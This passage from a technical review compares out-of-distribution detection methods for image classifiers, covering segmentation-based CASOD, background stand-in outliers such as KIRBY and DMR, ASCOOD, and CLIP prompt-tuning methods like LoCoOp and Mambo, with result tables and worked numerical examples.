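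Training rewards correct class predictions from the fused vector and from each view separately. Without the separate rewards, near-OOD AUROC fell from 89.68% to 88.19% in one set of tests, and far-OOD AUROC fell by 0.34 points. But rewarding predictions from the background view may make the model worse at rejecting some OOD images, which these averages would not show. It trains the model to predict "cow" from grass wherever the two go together, and the same reliance on background made Waterbirds classifiers accept lakes. A deer in a meadow would then have a background view typical of a cow. The foreground view may outweigh it, but this would need testing on spurious OOD images.

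CASOD also doesn't automatically treat an image with more background as less familiar. The distance can rise when the background is unusual for the class, so the method may flag the cow on the beach.

### Where CASOD gains and where it loses

Politowicz and colleagues compared CASOD with 13 scores that use only the original image. With 200 ImageNet classes as the familiar set, CASOD's average AUROC was 86.32% on near-OOD images and 95.79% on far-OOD images. ViM had the next-highest averages, at 79.68% and 92.35%. On far-OOD images, CASOD's FPR95 was 18.83%, compared with 39.24% for ViM. On near-OOD images, it was 60.83%, compared with 71.41% for ViM, so CASOD still accepted about three in five near-OOD images as familiar.

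The near-OOD figure averages over quite different cases. The next table gives AUROC in per cent for the best single-view score on each set, for CASOD, and for a version of CASOD that uses the softmax score instead of Mahalanobis distance.

| Unfamiliar images | Best single-view score | CASOD | CASOD with softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 other ImageNet classes | 84.39 | 85.03 | 89.68 |
| The remaining 800 ImageNet classes | 84.40 | 86.93 | 89.99 |
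| NINCO, objects outside ImageNet's classes | 86.04 | 89.96 | 89.00 |
| SSB-Hard, similar classes from ImageNet-21K | 78.77 | 82.54 | 83.23 |
| Food | 76.77 | 87.14 | 88.40 |

The first two rows are particularly useful because the familiar and unfamiliar photographs come from the same collection, so differences between datasets can't help much. The standard version of CASOD gains only 0.6 and 2.5 points there. The softmax version gains more than five points on both, which is decent evidence that the three views help the network tell objects apart. On far-OOD images the standard version does better, and the softmax version averages 91.71%, slightly below ViM. As with DFB's constant, the better choice depends on which unfamiliar images the system encounters.

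The same weakness seems to explain why CASOD lost to two single-view methods in a second experiment, which treated 100 random ImageNet classes as familiar and 30 others, called ImageNet-30, as unfamiliar. CASOD scored 85.42% on ImageNet-30, behind PCA at 86.40% and VRA at 85.69%. PCA's FPR95 was also lower, at 47.33% against CASOD's 52.93%. With softmax in place of Mahalanobis distance, CASOD would have led with 88.06%, so its lower score seems to come more from the distance measure than from the fused features. CASOD still had the highest averages of any method in this experiment, at 89.60% near and 97.31% far.

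CASOD takes about three times as long to train as a single-view network and, with batches of 128 images, needs 52.5 GiB of memory per graphics processor instead of 13.7. Its adapters keep the number of trainable weights to 48 million, compared with 259 million for three fully trained transformers. In use, the extra views and their fusion add 0.07 seconds to the network's calculation time, not counting segmentation.

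### What the segmenter brings with it

YOLOv5 learned to find objects from human annotations in COCO, information the single-view methods did not have. For another part of the system, Politowicz and colleagues rejected transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K because those networks may have seen the unfamiliar classes. The segmenter raises a milder form of this concern, since COCO's categories include donuts and cakes, which also appear in the Food set.

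Outside knowledge could help as the method intends, by showing the network where the object is. It could also provide a shortcut, because an empty mask produces a blank foreground view, which would be unusual input for a network trained mostly on filled ones. CASOD's most dramatic result is consistent with this shortcut. On photographs from iNaturalist, whose usual OOD subset shows plants, its FPR95 was 1.61%, compared with 54.31% for ViM. COCO has almost no plant categories, so blank foregrounds may have been common there. That is a guess, but counting them would be easy.

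Politowicz and colleagues ran several experiments to find the source of CASOD's gain over the single-view network. In one, they gave the single-view network as many trainable weights as CASOD. In another, they trained it with two extra altered copies of each image. CASOD still did better in both tests, so size and extra data probably don't explain the gain. In a third test, they trained the single-view network on the foreground and background views as additional pictures, and it also did worse than CASOD. This network used some information from the segmenter during training but, unlike CASOD, used none when judging a new image.

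They also replaced the segmentation with arbitrary pieces, using an off-centre crop as one view and the rest of the picture as the other. Results got worse, so the benefit doesn't come simply from having three views. Because the crops removed both the separation of object from surroundings and what YOLOv5 in particular has learned, we can't tell from this test which of the two produces the benefit.

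In a test on textures and NINCO, replacing YOLOv5 with U2-Net, a salient-object network trained on a different dataset, lowered CASOD's average AUROC from 96.14% to 83.51% and raised its FPR95 from 20.39% to 63.63%. This is clearly worse than the simplest baseline, the plain softmax score, which uses no segmentation and averages 91.1% AUROC and 46.9% FPR95 on the same two sets. Politowicz and colleagues looked at the masks and found that U2-Net often outlined the object correctly but included pieces of background.

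That result is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that CASOD is robust to segmentation quality. They base this on tests with textures or NINCO images as the familiar set, where CASOD still beat the other methods, though by a smaller margin for textures. Those tests changed the images but kept YOLOv5 as the segmenter. The comparison between segmenters is not perfectly even, because Politowicz and colleagues removed images that overlapped with U2-Net's training set and describe no such step for COCO, but a 12.6-point drop is too large to dismiss for that reason.

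CASOD was tested on skin lesions, which are unlike anything in COCO. Five kinds of lesion were in-distribution, while three other kinds and a set of unrelated medical images were out-of-distribution. CASOD's advantage nearly disappeared, with an average AUROC of 79.93% against 79.78% for the closest baseline. The proposed explanation for why it did no worse is that it keeps the original view, and so still learns everything a single-view model does. However, the U2-Net version also kept the original view and still performed poorly.

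The experiments support the claim that CASOD uses the content of the masks, and they suggest that much of its advantage depends on a segmenter suited to the images. They do not show how much of the benefit comes from locating the object and how much comes from the segmenter's output itself indicating which images are unfamiliar. One could first test how well mask size alone flags the same unfamiliar images. One could also build the segmenter from the familiar images only, as DFB does with its class activation maps, and run CASOD on those masks.

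## Training on backgrounds as stand-in outliers

A detector can also use backgrounds only during training and then score whole photographs without a mask. The developers of the cow, sheep and horse classifier can remove the cow from a training photograph and train the network to reject what remains. The edited picture is a stand-in outlier, an image or feature made from training data that the network learns to treat as unfamiliar. The developers could instead collect real unfamiliar images, such as thousands of photographs of deer, but these wouldn't cover everything the system might later receive, such as a llama or a tractor.

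The argument for training on backgrounds is that nobody can collect the real outliers in advance, and unfamiliar images often have the same backgrounds as familiar ones, so a familiar image without its object is a useful negative example. Each step of this argument is open to question.

### Testing the premises

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich published in 2018, challenges the first premise. It fine-tunes the classifier on a huge collection of outside images, excluding any that show known classes. The variety of these images is meant to make up for not knowing which outliers the classifier will meet. In 2023, Kim, Kong and colleagues compared it with KIRBY, their method for making outliers out of backgrounds, in *Key Feature Replacement of In-Distribution Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Outlier exposure was slightly better with CIFAR-10 as the familiar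 set (98.34% AUROC against 97.82%) and much worse with CIFAR-100 (84.60% against 93.11%). When Choi and Na reran both methods in *DMR* on a partly different group of test sets, the gap on CIFAR-100 shrank to 90.50% against 91.81%, and more than half of the remaining gap came from images of random noise.

The choice of outside images can matter a great deal. Regmi's *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2026) tested outlier exposure with photographs of cars as the outliers. Compared with the softmax score of an ordinary classifier, this lowered FPR95 from 60.41% to 33.26% on the spurious OOD images for Waterbirds, but raised it from 56.00% to 100% on those for CelebA. The first premise, that nobody can collect a representative set of outliers, is right, but an unrepresentative set sometimes helps.

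To support the second premise, Kim and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and tested it on the classes of CIFAR-100. It labelled pictures of the sea "ship" with an average confidence of about 0.6, and mountains "airplane" with about 0.4, where 0.1 would be ideal. This is good evidence that a familiar background can raise confidence, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar objects, because these pictures are all background. The premise also clearly fails for house numbers, which most of these papers use as a test.

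Pei's slides for the ICLR 2024 paper define OOD images as differing from the training set in both category and domain. That definition excludes the deer in the meadow, and it makes it puzzling that backgrounds from the training set help at all. Pei's plots suggest that they may help because of where they fall in the network's features. In a two-dimensional projection of those features, the stand-ins lie between the familiar images and the unfamiliar ones, so a boundary that excludes the stand-ins also excludes the unfamiliar images. Such projections can distort distances, so the plots are only weak evidence for this explanation.

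The last step is the weakest. A network trained to separate cows in meadows from empty meadows can succeed by detecting any large animal, in which case it would also accept a deer. Background stand-ins teach the network that an object must be present, but they don't obviously teach it which objects belong to the known classes.

### KIRBY: erasing the object and filling the hole

KIRBY starts with a class activation map for the labelled class and erases every position in the image where the rescaled map is at least 0.3, the threshold Kim and colleagues set. In the nine-square cow photograph, this removes the whole animal.

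An inpainting algorithm called fast marching then fills the hole from its edge inwards, using the surrounding colours, so blurred grass replaces the cow. Finally, a small two-layer rejection network learns to tell the original images from the edited ones. Its input is the classifier's features, and the classifier stays frozen, so the classifier's accuracy on familiar images can't fall. One version, KIRBY-B, has a single yes-or-no output, and the other, KIRBY-M, has an output for each known class plus one for "unfamiliar".

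Half the time, training also replaces the edited picture with a crop from it, to stop the network from relying on traces of the inpainting. The crop is a quarter of the image's size and is taken as far from the filled hole as possible.

The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over six unfamiliar sets. STL-10 has larger photographs, 96 pixels square, but only 5,000 training images.

| Familiar set | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis | KIRBY-M | KIRBY-B |
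|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.18 | 92.24 | 93.89 | 97.03 | 97.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.00 | 78.99 | 86.10 | 92.31 | 93.11 |
| STL-10 | 74.40 | 79.61 | 80.21 | 89.50 | 88.79 |

These are large gains, but four of the six unfamiliar sets contain scenes and the other two contain textures and house numbers. None includes unfamiliar animals to tell apart from familiar ones. Even on scenes, the results are uneven. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, KIRBY-B accepted 72.72% of the Places photographs as familiar, although it had trained on backgrounds, compared with 78.78% for the best of the older scores.

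Choi and Na's rerun included Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of object photographs. This is the closest either paper comes to testing new objects, although they used a cropped version, so some objects may be incomplete. The stand-ins did not help on this test. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, KIRBY's AUROC was 91.91%, compared with 95.92% for plain energy.

### How much does finding the object matter?

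Kim and colleagues also measured what each step of KIRBY-M contributes, again in AUROC:

| Stand-in outliers | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random area blanked out | 95.16 | 83.35 |
| Object region blanked out | 95.30 | 84.28 |
| Object region inpainted | 96.33 | 87.76 |
| Inpainted, with distant crops | 97.03 | 89.50 |

In the first two rows, replacing the activation map with a randomly placed mask lowered the score by surprisingly little, 0.14 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on STL-10. The random masks covered 25% to 50% of the image, so they would often have covered part of the object, which may partly explain the small difference. But inpainting and cropping contributed far more than locating the object did. The obvious missing experiment is a random mask followed by both steps. If its results came close to 97.03% and 89.50%, KIRBY would be a method for making slightly damaged images,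 and separating foreground from background would have little to do with its success.

Comparisons of activation maps support the same conclusion. Grad-CAM locates objects less accurately than a variant called Layer-CAM (53.99% against 57.83% in a standard test), but their average FPR95 was nearly identical (30.86% and 30.83%). The choice of layer mattered more. Taking the map from an early layer, which responds to edges and textures, raised Layer-CAM's FPR95 to 38.20%, presumably because such a map leaves much of the object in place.

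KIRBY also beat the methods it was compared with when the familiar set was Fashion-MNIST, which consists of grey pictures of clothes on a black background. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the method doesn't need rich backgrounds. It could equally mean that the benefit doesn't come from backgrounds, since removing a shirt and filling the hole from its black surroundings leaves an almost blank picture.

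The researchers' explanation is that outliers work best when they resemble familiar images. They measured the distance between the two sets in the classifier's feature space. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 74.48 after erasing to 64.15 after inpainting and 55.00 with crops, and detection improved at each step. These three results are weak evidence for the explanation because each step also changed the images in other ways.

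DMR (Disentangling Marginal Representations) is a follow-up to KIRBY that shares one of its authors and disputes part of this explanation. Choi and Na use an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, the latent vector, into a picture. They find the latent vector $E(x)$ of a training image, subtract the average $\mu_y$ for its class, and do the same for images of other classes. The stand-in is

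$$\tilde{x} = G\Big(a \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(E(x_i)-\mu_{y_i}\big)\Big)$$

where $G$ is the generator, $k$ is 5 and $a$ is a random number between 1 and 3. If a cow photograph has the latent vector (5, 2) and the average cow has (4, 0), the part that goes into the mixture is (1, 2). Nothing in this procedure locates an object, so it also works on pictures that don't have a clear one.

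The resulting images often look unlike any natural photograph, yet Choi and Na report an average AUROC of 97.67% on CIFAR-10 and 92.50% on CIFAR-100, compared with 96.28% and 91.81% for KIRBY. Mixing without subtracting the class averages gave only 95.27% and 89.80%, so removing the class information matters. They conclude that outliers needn't look similar to familiar images to a person. This is broadly consistent with the work of Kim and colleagues, who measured closeness in the classifier's features, where a strange-looking picture may be close to a photograph of a cow.

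The paper's claim that DMR needs only the familiar images is also uncertain. Choi and Na mention one generator trained on CIFAR-10 and one trained on ImageNet. If the ImageNet generator produced the outliers for CIFAR-100, that test relied on more than a million outside photographs.

### Taking background features from inside the network

Pei avoids editing pictures at all. The classifier's own confidence sorts the positions in each feature map into familiar, unfamiliar and unused, and the first two groups train an extra output. The reasoning behind the extra output is that the probability of a class has two factors:

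$$P(\text{cow} \mid x) = P(\text{cow} \mid x,\ x \text{ familiar}) \cdot P(x \text{ familiar} \mid x)$$

A softmax gives only the first. For the deer photograph it was 0.936, and if the extra output put the second factor at 0.1, the product would be about 0.09. Both outputs train together, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}(\hat{y}, y) + \beta\, \mathrm{CE}(\hat{y}^{\,\text{ood}}, y^{\text{ood}})$$

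$\mathrm{CE}$ is cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. The first term compares the predicted class with the true one. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, compares the extra output with the labels for individual positions. At test time, the extra output takes the average of the features over the whole image as input, and the OOD score is one minus the probability it assigns to "familiar".

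With ImageNet as the familiar set, Pei reports an FPR95 of 14.80% on iNaturalist, compared with 54.99% for the softmax score. Pei's reported margins over other methods imply an FPR95 of about 39% on Places and 29% on SUN, another collection of scenes, compared with 64.92% and 59.26% for the energy score. The gain on iNaturalist may be large partly because its images show plants. Leaves and flowers are common backgrounds in ImageNet, so a network that has learned to reject backgrounds has probably learned to reject many plants.

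Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, choose background positions in a similar way but add no new output. They start from a trained classifier and collect every local feature vector that gives the image's true class a probability below $\delta$. They set $\delta$ to 0.1 for ten classes and 0.01 for a hundred, so a position counts as background if it points to the right class less strongly than a uniform guess would. Fine-tuning then shortens these vectors. If $S$ is the set of them, the added loss is

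$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LF}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{z \in S} \max\big(\lVert z \rVert_2 - \mu,\ 0\big)$$

where $\lVert z \rVert_2$ is the L2 norm, the ordinary length of the vector, and $\mu$ is a margin between 1 and 3, depending on the dataset. Vectors shorter than $\mu$ add nothing. The total loss is this term plus the usual cross-entropy.

Shorter feature vectors lower the confidence because the logits are, apart from a constant, proportional to the vector's length. Suppose there are two classes, cow with weights (1, 0) and sheep with weights (−1, 1), and a patch of grass has the features (4, 3), a vector of length 5. The logits are 4 and −1, so the cow probability is $1/(1+e^{-5})$, or 0.993. Shrinking the vector to length 1 gives (0.8, 0.6) and logits of 0.8 and −0.2. Cow is still the more likely class, but its probability falls to $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.731. The energy rises from −4.01 to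 −1.11, so both scores now indicate a less familiar input.

The feature vector for a whole image is the average of its local ones, so it can't be longer than their average length. An empty meadow whose local vectors all have length 1 or less therefore has a short vector. But if four of nine patches show the deer and have vectors of length 10, and the other five show grass and have vectors of length 1, the average can be as long as 5. Whether the detector flags the image then depends on how cow-like the deer patches look, which the new loss hasn't trained the network to judge.

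The results fit this reading. By default, Ye and colleagues score images with ReAct, which clips unusually large features before computing the energy. Here is its FPR95 before and after fine-tuning, in per cent, with 100 ImageNet classes as the familiar set:

| Unfamiliar images | ReAct | ReAct after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 30.60 | 34.62 |
| SUN scenes | 47.55 | 25.93 |
| Places scenes | 47.21 | 36.80 |
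| Textures | 50.89 | 29.98 |

Detection improved a lot on scenes and textures but got slightly worse on iNaturalist, where the plants are usually the main subject of the photograph. Ye and colleagues write that their method is most effective on unfamiliar images that are semantically similar to familiar ones, but the table supports a different claim, that it works on images with similar backgrounds. On textures, it did much worse than a contrastive method, which had an FPR95 of 7.97%. They attribute this to textures having quite different features from natural photographs.

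The fine-tuning does help other scores. On CIFAR-100 it cut FPR95 from 69.41% to 35.20% for the energy score and from 78.29% to 48.37% for the softmax score. With ReAct, the average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 34.82%, about ten points lower than that of the strongest competitor, which trains on artificially generated images. On CIFAR-10 the same competitor had the lower rate, 11.17% against 15.35%.

Both methods can mistake an object from another known class for background. If sheep are also a known class and one stands behind the cow in a picture labelled "cow", the sheep's patches have a low cow probability. Pei's rule then marks them as unfamiliar, and Ye and colleagues' loss shortens their features. It would be easy to count how many of the selected positions the classifier confidently assigns to another known class. If there are many, retraining without them would show how much harm they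 did.

### Disturbing only the pixels that identify the class

Regmi's method, ASCOOD, removes neither the object nor the background. It asks which pixels the network uses to recognise the class, and changes those. The gradient $G$ of the true class's logit gives, for each pixel, how fast the logit rises as that pixel gets brighter. After setting all but the largest gradients to zero, ASCOOD adds a multiple of what is left to the image:

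$$x' = x + \alpha\, G_{\text{inv}}$$

Suppose the bird logit has a gradient of 2 at a pixel on the bird's beak and 0.1 at a pixel of water. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and only the larger gradient kept, the beak pixel changes by 1, the water pixel doesn't change, and the bird logit rises by roughly 2 × 1 = 2. With a large enough $\alpha$, the bird's features become unrecognisable, while the network's confidence in the bird class, if anything, increases. The network is then trained to give every class the same probability on such images, alongside its normal training on the originals.

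Regmi's ASCOOD also rescales each feature vector to a mean of zero and a fixed spread, so every image's vector has the same length. Ye and colleagues use length as the evidence that an image is unfamiliar, but in ASCOOD only the vector's direction can reflect the network's uncertainty.

The spurious-OOD results are the best reported for any method in this family. On Waterbirds, FPR95 was 11.37% and AUROC 97.48%, while the next-lowest FPR95 among about thirty other methods was 31.71%. On CelebA, FPR95 was 42.62%, against 50.38% for the runner-up. Accuracy on familiar birds barely changed, from 93.72% to 93.59%. *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (Regmi, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports an FPR95 of 10.02% for ordinary unfamiliar images on the Waterbirds classifier. This is close to the 11.37% for spurious OOD images, so the familiar background no longer made detection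 much harder.

On CelebA, where a background mask can't help, a pixel-level method can in principle disturb the hair without changing the rest of the face, but the result is still moderate.

Regmi also tested the method on unfamiliar objects that closely resemble the known ones, by holding back some car models and aircraft types from training. On cars, the softmax score of an ordinary classifier had an FPR95 of 58.17%. Shuffling the important pixels, which comes closest to simply destroying the object, gave 63.84%, subtracting the gradient gave 60.20%, and adding the gradient gave 40.76%. On aircraft, the three versions had nearly the same FPR95, between 47.94% and 50.15%, but adding the gradient had the best AUROC by about six points.

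This is more relevant to the deer than any test of KIRBY. It suggests that an image with the object merely ruined is too easy an outlier to teach fine distinctions, but one that still activates the class output is hard enough. Regmi discusses KIRBY but doesn't test against it, so it is not known whether ASCOOD would beat inpainted backgrounds on the same images.

ASCOOD assumes that the largest gradients fall on the object. If a classifier has learned to recognise waterbirds by the water, the largest gradients may fall on the water, and ASCOOD would then disturb the background and keep the bird. This is easy to check on Waterbirds because the position of every pasted bird is known. One can measure the share of disturbed pixels that lie inside the bird as training proceeds. Repeating the measurement at several strengths of correlation between bird type and background would show when the assumption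 fails.

### Signs of failure, and controls for them

Inpainting leaves blur and odd seams, and a rejection network may learn to recognise those instead of the object's absence. Such a network typically separates the stand-ins from the originals almost perfectly but does poorly on real unfamiliar photographs. KIRBY's results on STL-10 look a little like this, since KIRBY-B accepted only 1.01% of house numbers but 76.29% of textures. The house-number images are enlarged from 32 pixels wide to 96, which makes them blurry, much like an inpainted hole. This is only a suspicion, because Mahalanobis distance, which involves no inpainting, also accepted just 5.13% of the house numbers.

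To test whether the detector is responding to the inpainting itself, one can inpaint part of the background in familiar test photographs, such as pictures of cows, and leave the cow whole. The inpainted area should have the size and shape of a typical object. These are still pictures of cows, so the detector should flag about 5% of them, as it does with unedited ones. If it flags far more, say 40%, it is responding to the editing. Adding such pictures to the training set as familiar examples would stop the detector from relying on signs of editing.

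Methods that work on features leave no seams, but as with CLIP's patches, the vector for grass beside a cow may contain some information about the cow. The network could then learn to reject grass beside a cow but react differently to an empty field. Comparing the scores of grass patches from cow pictures with those from photographs of empty meadows would show whether this happens.

Remnants of the object cause the opposite problem. Choi and Na show stand-ins made by KIRBY in which parts of the object survive. A network trained on them learns to treat a cow's legs as a sign that an image is unfamiliar, so it will tend to raise false alarms on cows half hidden behind a fence. Researchers can test for this by cropping familiar photographs so that only part of the animal remains, and comparing the false alarms with those of the same classifier using a score that involved no stand-ins. They can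 then lower KIRBY's threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 and 0.1, which erases more of each picture, and retrain the network. If the false alarms fall as the erased area grows, the remnants were causing them.

Some ImageNet classes, such as "seashore" and "valley", are themselves scenes. A network trained to reject the sea in pictures of ships will get conflicting training signals about the seashore. Average results can hide this problem. If a classifier has 1,000 equally common classes and the detector rejects every image from ten of them, those ten add only one percentage point to the false-alarm rate, well within the 5% that the threshold allows. The false-alarm rate therefore has to be computed for each class. If it is high for "seashore", the control is to retrain without the stand-ins taken from pictures of ships and other things at sea, then check whether the rate falls for "seashore" and stays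 the same for the other classes.

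## Separating patches with a vision-language model

KIRBY, DFB and Pei's method learn about backgrounds from a full training set. With CLIP, developers can try something similar using one to sixteen labelled photographs per class, because CLIP has already been trained on captioned images and a program can use it to compare each patch of a photograph with the class names. The drawback is that the program usually uses the same comparisons to decide both which patches are background and how familiar the whole image looks.

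### Comparing images and patches with class names

CLIP classifies a photograph with the same comparison that the MCM score uses. An image encoder turns the photograph into a vector, a text encoder does the same for each class caption, and a softmax turns the cosine similarities $s_k$ between the photograph and the captions into class probabilities $p_k$. The softmax's temperature, $T$, controls how much small differences in similarity matter. If a photograph has similarities of 0.30 with cow, 0.26 with sheep and 0.25 with horse, the probabilities at $T = 0.01$, a common setting for classification, are 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007. At $T = 1$ they are 0.343, 0.330 and 0.327. The predicted class is the same, but the flatter probabilities work better for detection. In one test on ImageNet in *GL-MCM* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023), raising $T$ from 0.01 to 1 lowered FPR95 from 50.72% to 35.25%.

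The image encoder normally merges its patch vectors into a single vector, then projects that into the space it shares with the captions. Since the projection is linear, it can be applied to each patch vector before merging, much as class activation mapping applies the class weights before averaging. Leaving out the merging step gives one vector per patch that can be compared with the captions, with no extra training. ViT-B/16, the version of CLIP used for nearly all the results below, divides the image into 14 × 14 patches. Each patch $i$ has its own similarity $s_{i,k}$ and probability $p_{i,k}$ for every class $k$.

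### Learning a prompt from a few photographs

The wording of the caption affects the class vectors, and no wording is obviously best. CoOp replaces the words before the class name with 16 learned vectors, called the prompt, which all classes share. Training adjusts the prompt so that each labelled photograph matches its own class more closely than the others. Both encoders stay frozen, so training changes only 16 × 512 = 8,192 numbers and needs very little data. "One-shot" training uses one photograph per class, and "16-shot" training uses sixteen. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 16-shot training uses 16,000 photographs instead of 1.28 million.

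CoOp was designed for classification, and Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) point out in *LoCoOp* that it also pulls class vectors towards backgrounds. The vector of a cow photograph contains information about the meadow as well as the cow, so pulling the class vector for "cow" towards such photographs also pulls it towards meadows. This raises the cow probability of a deer standing in a meadow.

### LoCoOp: making background patches match no class

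LoCoOp adds a second training goal to CoOp. It first picks out the background patches of each training photograph with the top-$K$ rule from the discussion of masks. If $y$ is the true class, the background is

$$J = \{\, i : \text{the rank of } p_{i,y} \text{ among all classes is greater than } K \,\}$$

For ImageNet, Miyai and colleagues set $K$ to 200, so a patch of a cow photograph counts as background if at least 200 other classes match it better than "cow" does. The selection changes during training because the prompt changes the probabilities.

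The loss for one photograph is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln p_y + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j \in J}\sum_{k} p_{j,k}\ln p_{j,k}$$

The first term is CoOp's cross-entropy for the whole image. The second is the negative entropy of the class probabilities, averaged over the background patches and multiplied by $\lambda = 0.25$. Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely, so minimising this term pushes background patches towards matching every class equally.

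Suppose the known classes are cow, sheep, horse and goat, and $K = 2$. A patch of grass in a cow photograph has probabilities of 0.15 for cow, 0.50 for sheep, 0.30 for horse and 0.05 for goat. Cow ranks third, outside the top two, so the patch is background. Its entropy is 1.14, while the maximum for four classes is ln 4 = 1.39. If this is the only background patch and the whole photograph has a cow probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.223 − 0.25 × 1.14 = −0.06. Changing the patch's probabilities to 0.25, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 would raise its entropy to 1.38 and lower the loss to −0.12.

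The image encoder is frozen, so the patch's vector can't change. Only the prompt changes, which moves all four class vectors. In this example, that mainly makes "sheep" match grass less well.

### GL-MCM: adding the best patch to the score

LoCoOp can use the ordinary MCM score at test time, but it works better with GL-MCM, which adds a term for the patches. With the sign reversed, the score is

$$S_{\text{GL}}(x) = -\Big(\max_k p_k + \gamma \max_{i,k} p_{i,k}\Big)$$

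The first term comes from the whole image, and the second comes from the single patch that best matches any class. The second term is meant for photographs in which a known object is small or appears with other things. Both terms use $T = 1$. The weight $\gamma$ is 1 in LoCoOp and 0.5 for ImageNet in *GL-MCM*.

In an invented example, a small cow and a deer both have a best whole-image probability of 0.34. The cow's best patch has a probability of 0.37 and the deer's has 0.34, so with $\gamma = 1$ the scores are −0.71 and −0.68, and the deer is rated slightly more unfamiliar. But if even one patch in the deer photograph also reaches 0.37, the scores are equal again.

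That risk is large, because the maximum covers 196 patches and 1,000 classes, and almost any picture will contain a patch that resembles one of the classes. In tests by Miyai and colleagues without training on the familiar images, the patch term alone had an average FPR95 of 73.59% on the four usual unfamiliar sets for ImageNet (iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures). On Textures it was 92.39%, close to the 95% expected from random scoring. The whole-image term alone averaged 42.74% across the four sets, and adding the two terms lowered the average to 35.25%, so the patch term adds useful information even though it is a poor detector by itself.

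### How much the choice of patches matters

With 16 shots and the GL-MCM score, Miyai and colleagues report that LoCoOp lowered average FPR95 from CoOp's 30.67% to 28.66% and raised AUROC from 91.82% to 93.52%. The gain came mostly from the scene datasets, with FPR95 falling from 28.48% to 23.44% on SUN and from 36.49% to 32.87% on Places. On iNaturalist, it rose from 14.60% to 16.05%. Methods that train on backgrounds often improve most on scenes, although with a ResNet-50 image encoder LoCoOp's largest gain was on iNaturalist.

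Accuracy on familiar images fell from 72.1% to 71.7%. Miyai and colleagues suggest that the model had been using backgrounds to recognise objects, such as grass to recognise dogs, and that LoCoOp removes some of this information. Training LoCoOp takes about 1.4 times as long as training CoOp.

Miyai and colleagues also tried values of $K$ from 0 to 1,000. At $K = 0$, every patch counts as background, including the cow, and detection gets worse. It improves sharply by $K = 100$ and stays good from 200 onwards. Even at $K = 980$, where only about one patch per photograph counts as background, LoCoOp clearly outperforms CoOp, which is the same as LoCoOp with $K = 1{,}000$. They conclude that $K$ is easy to choose. The result also suggests that LoCoOp doesn't need a complete map of the background, because most of the benefit comes from a few patches that plainly do not match the true class.

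Choosing the wrong patches does cause harm, however. The table compares three selection rules with 16 shots, and CoOp, which selects none.

| Patches that count as background | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None (CoOp) | 30.67 | 91.82 |
| True class ranks below 200th | 28.66 | 93.52 |
| True class has a probability below 1/1,000 | 28.65 | 93.27 |
| Class probabilities have low entropy | 36.38 | 91.18 |

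The last rule has a higher FPR95 than CoOp. Miyai and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of choosing its threshold, but a patch with low entropy matches a few classes strongly, so it probably often shows the object itself. Training such patches to match no class would then make the model worse at recognizing the object, such as a cow.

### Trusting confident photographs more

*Self-Calibrated Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yu, Zhu et al., 2024) shows ImageNet photographs in which many of the patches that CLIP selects as background belong to the object. The selection looked worse in photographs that the model classified with low confidence. LoCoOp also detected unfamiliar images less well after training on low-confidence photographs than after training on high-confidence ones. This doesn't prove that wrong patches were the cause, because low-confidence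 photographs may be poor training examples for other reasons too.

Their method, SCT, keeps the top-$K$ rule but changes the weights of the two losses. If $p_y$ is the model's probability for the true class, SCT multiplies the classification loss by $1 - p_y$ and the background loss by $p_y$. A cow photograph with $p_y = 0.9$ therefore trains the prompt mainly on background, and one with $p_y = 0.2$ trains it mainly on cows. This reduces the damage from bad patches only if a high $p_y$ indicates good patches, but $p_y$ is also high when the model recognises the cow largely by the grass.

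### Mambo: a separate prompt for the background

LoCoOp and SCT treat any patch that doesn't match the true class as background, so inaccurate class similarities lead them to select the wrong patches. *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* introduces Mambo, which tries to reduce this dependence. Mambo adds a second prompt of 64 learned vectors with no class name, which the text encoder turns into one vector for "background". The background similarity $b_i$ of each patch is its cosine similarity with that vector.

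The background prompt is the same for all photographs, so Mambo refines $b_i$ using the similarity between the patch and the true class:

$$b_i' = b_i\,\big[(1-p_y) + p_y\,\Delta_i\big], \qquad \Delta_i = \frac{\max_j s_{j,y} - s_{i,y}}{\max_j s_{j,y} - \min_j s_{j,y}}$$

$\Delta_i$ is 0 for the patch most like a cow and 1 for the patch least like one. If the model's confidence in the class is high, class similarity strongly affects the result, and if it is low, $b_i$ hardly changes.

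Mambo then treats a patch as background if $b_i'$ is above the threshold

$$\theta = \bar{b} - \alpha\,(2p_y - 1)\,\sigma$$

where $\bar{b}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the patches of that photograph, and $\alpha = 1$. A confident prediction lowers the threshold and so yields more background patches. The reasoning is that an uncertain photograph should mostly help the model to learn the class, while one it already classifies well can be used to suppress background.

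Here is an invented cow photograph with only four patches:

| Patch | Similarity to "cow" | Background similarity | Refined, $p_y = 0.8$ | Refined, $p_y = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Hide | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Grass | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Sky | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

At $p_y = 0.2$ the threshold is 0.23, and only the grass and sky count as background. At $p_y = 0.8$ the refinement separates the head from the grass much more clearly, but the threshold falls to 0.10 and the hide counts as background too.

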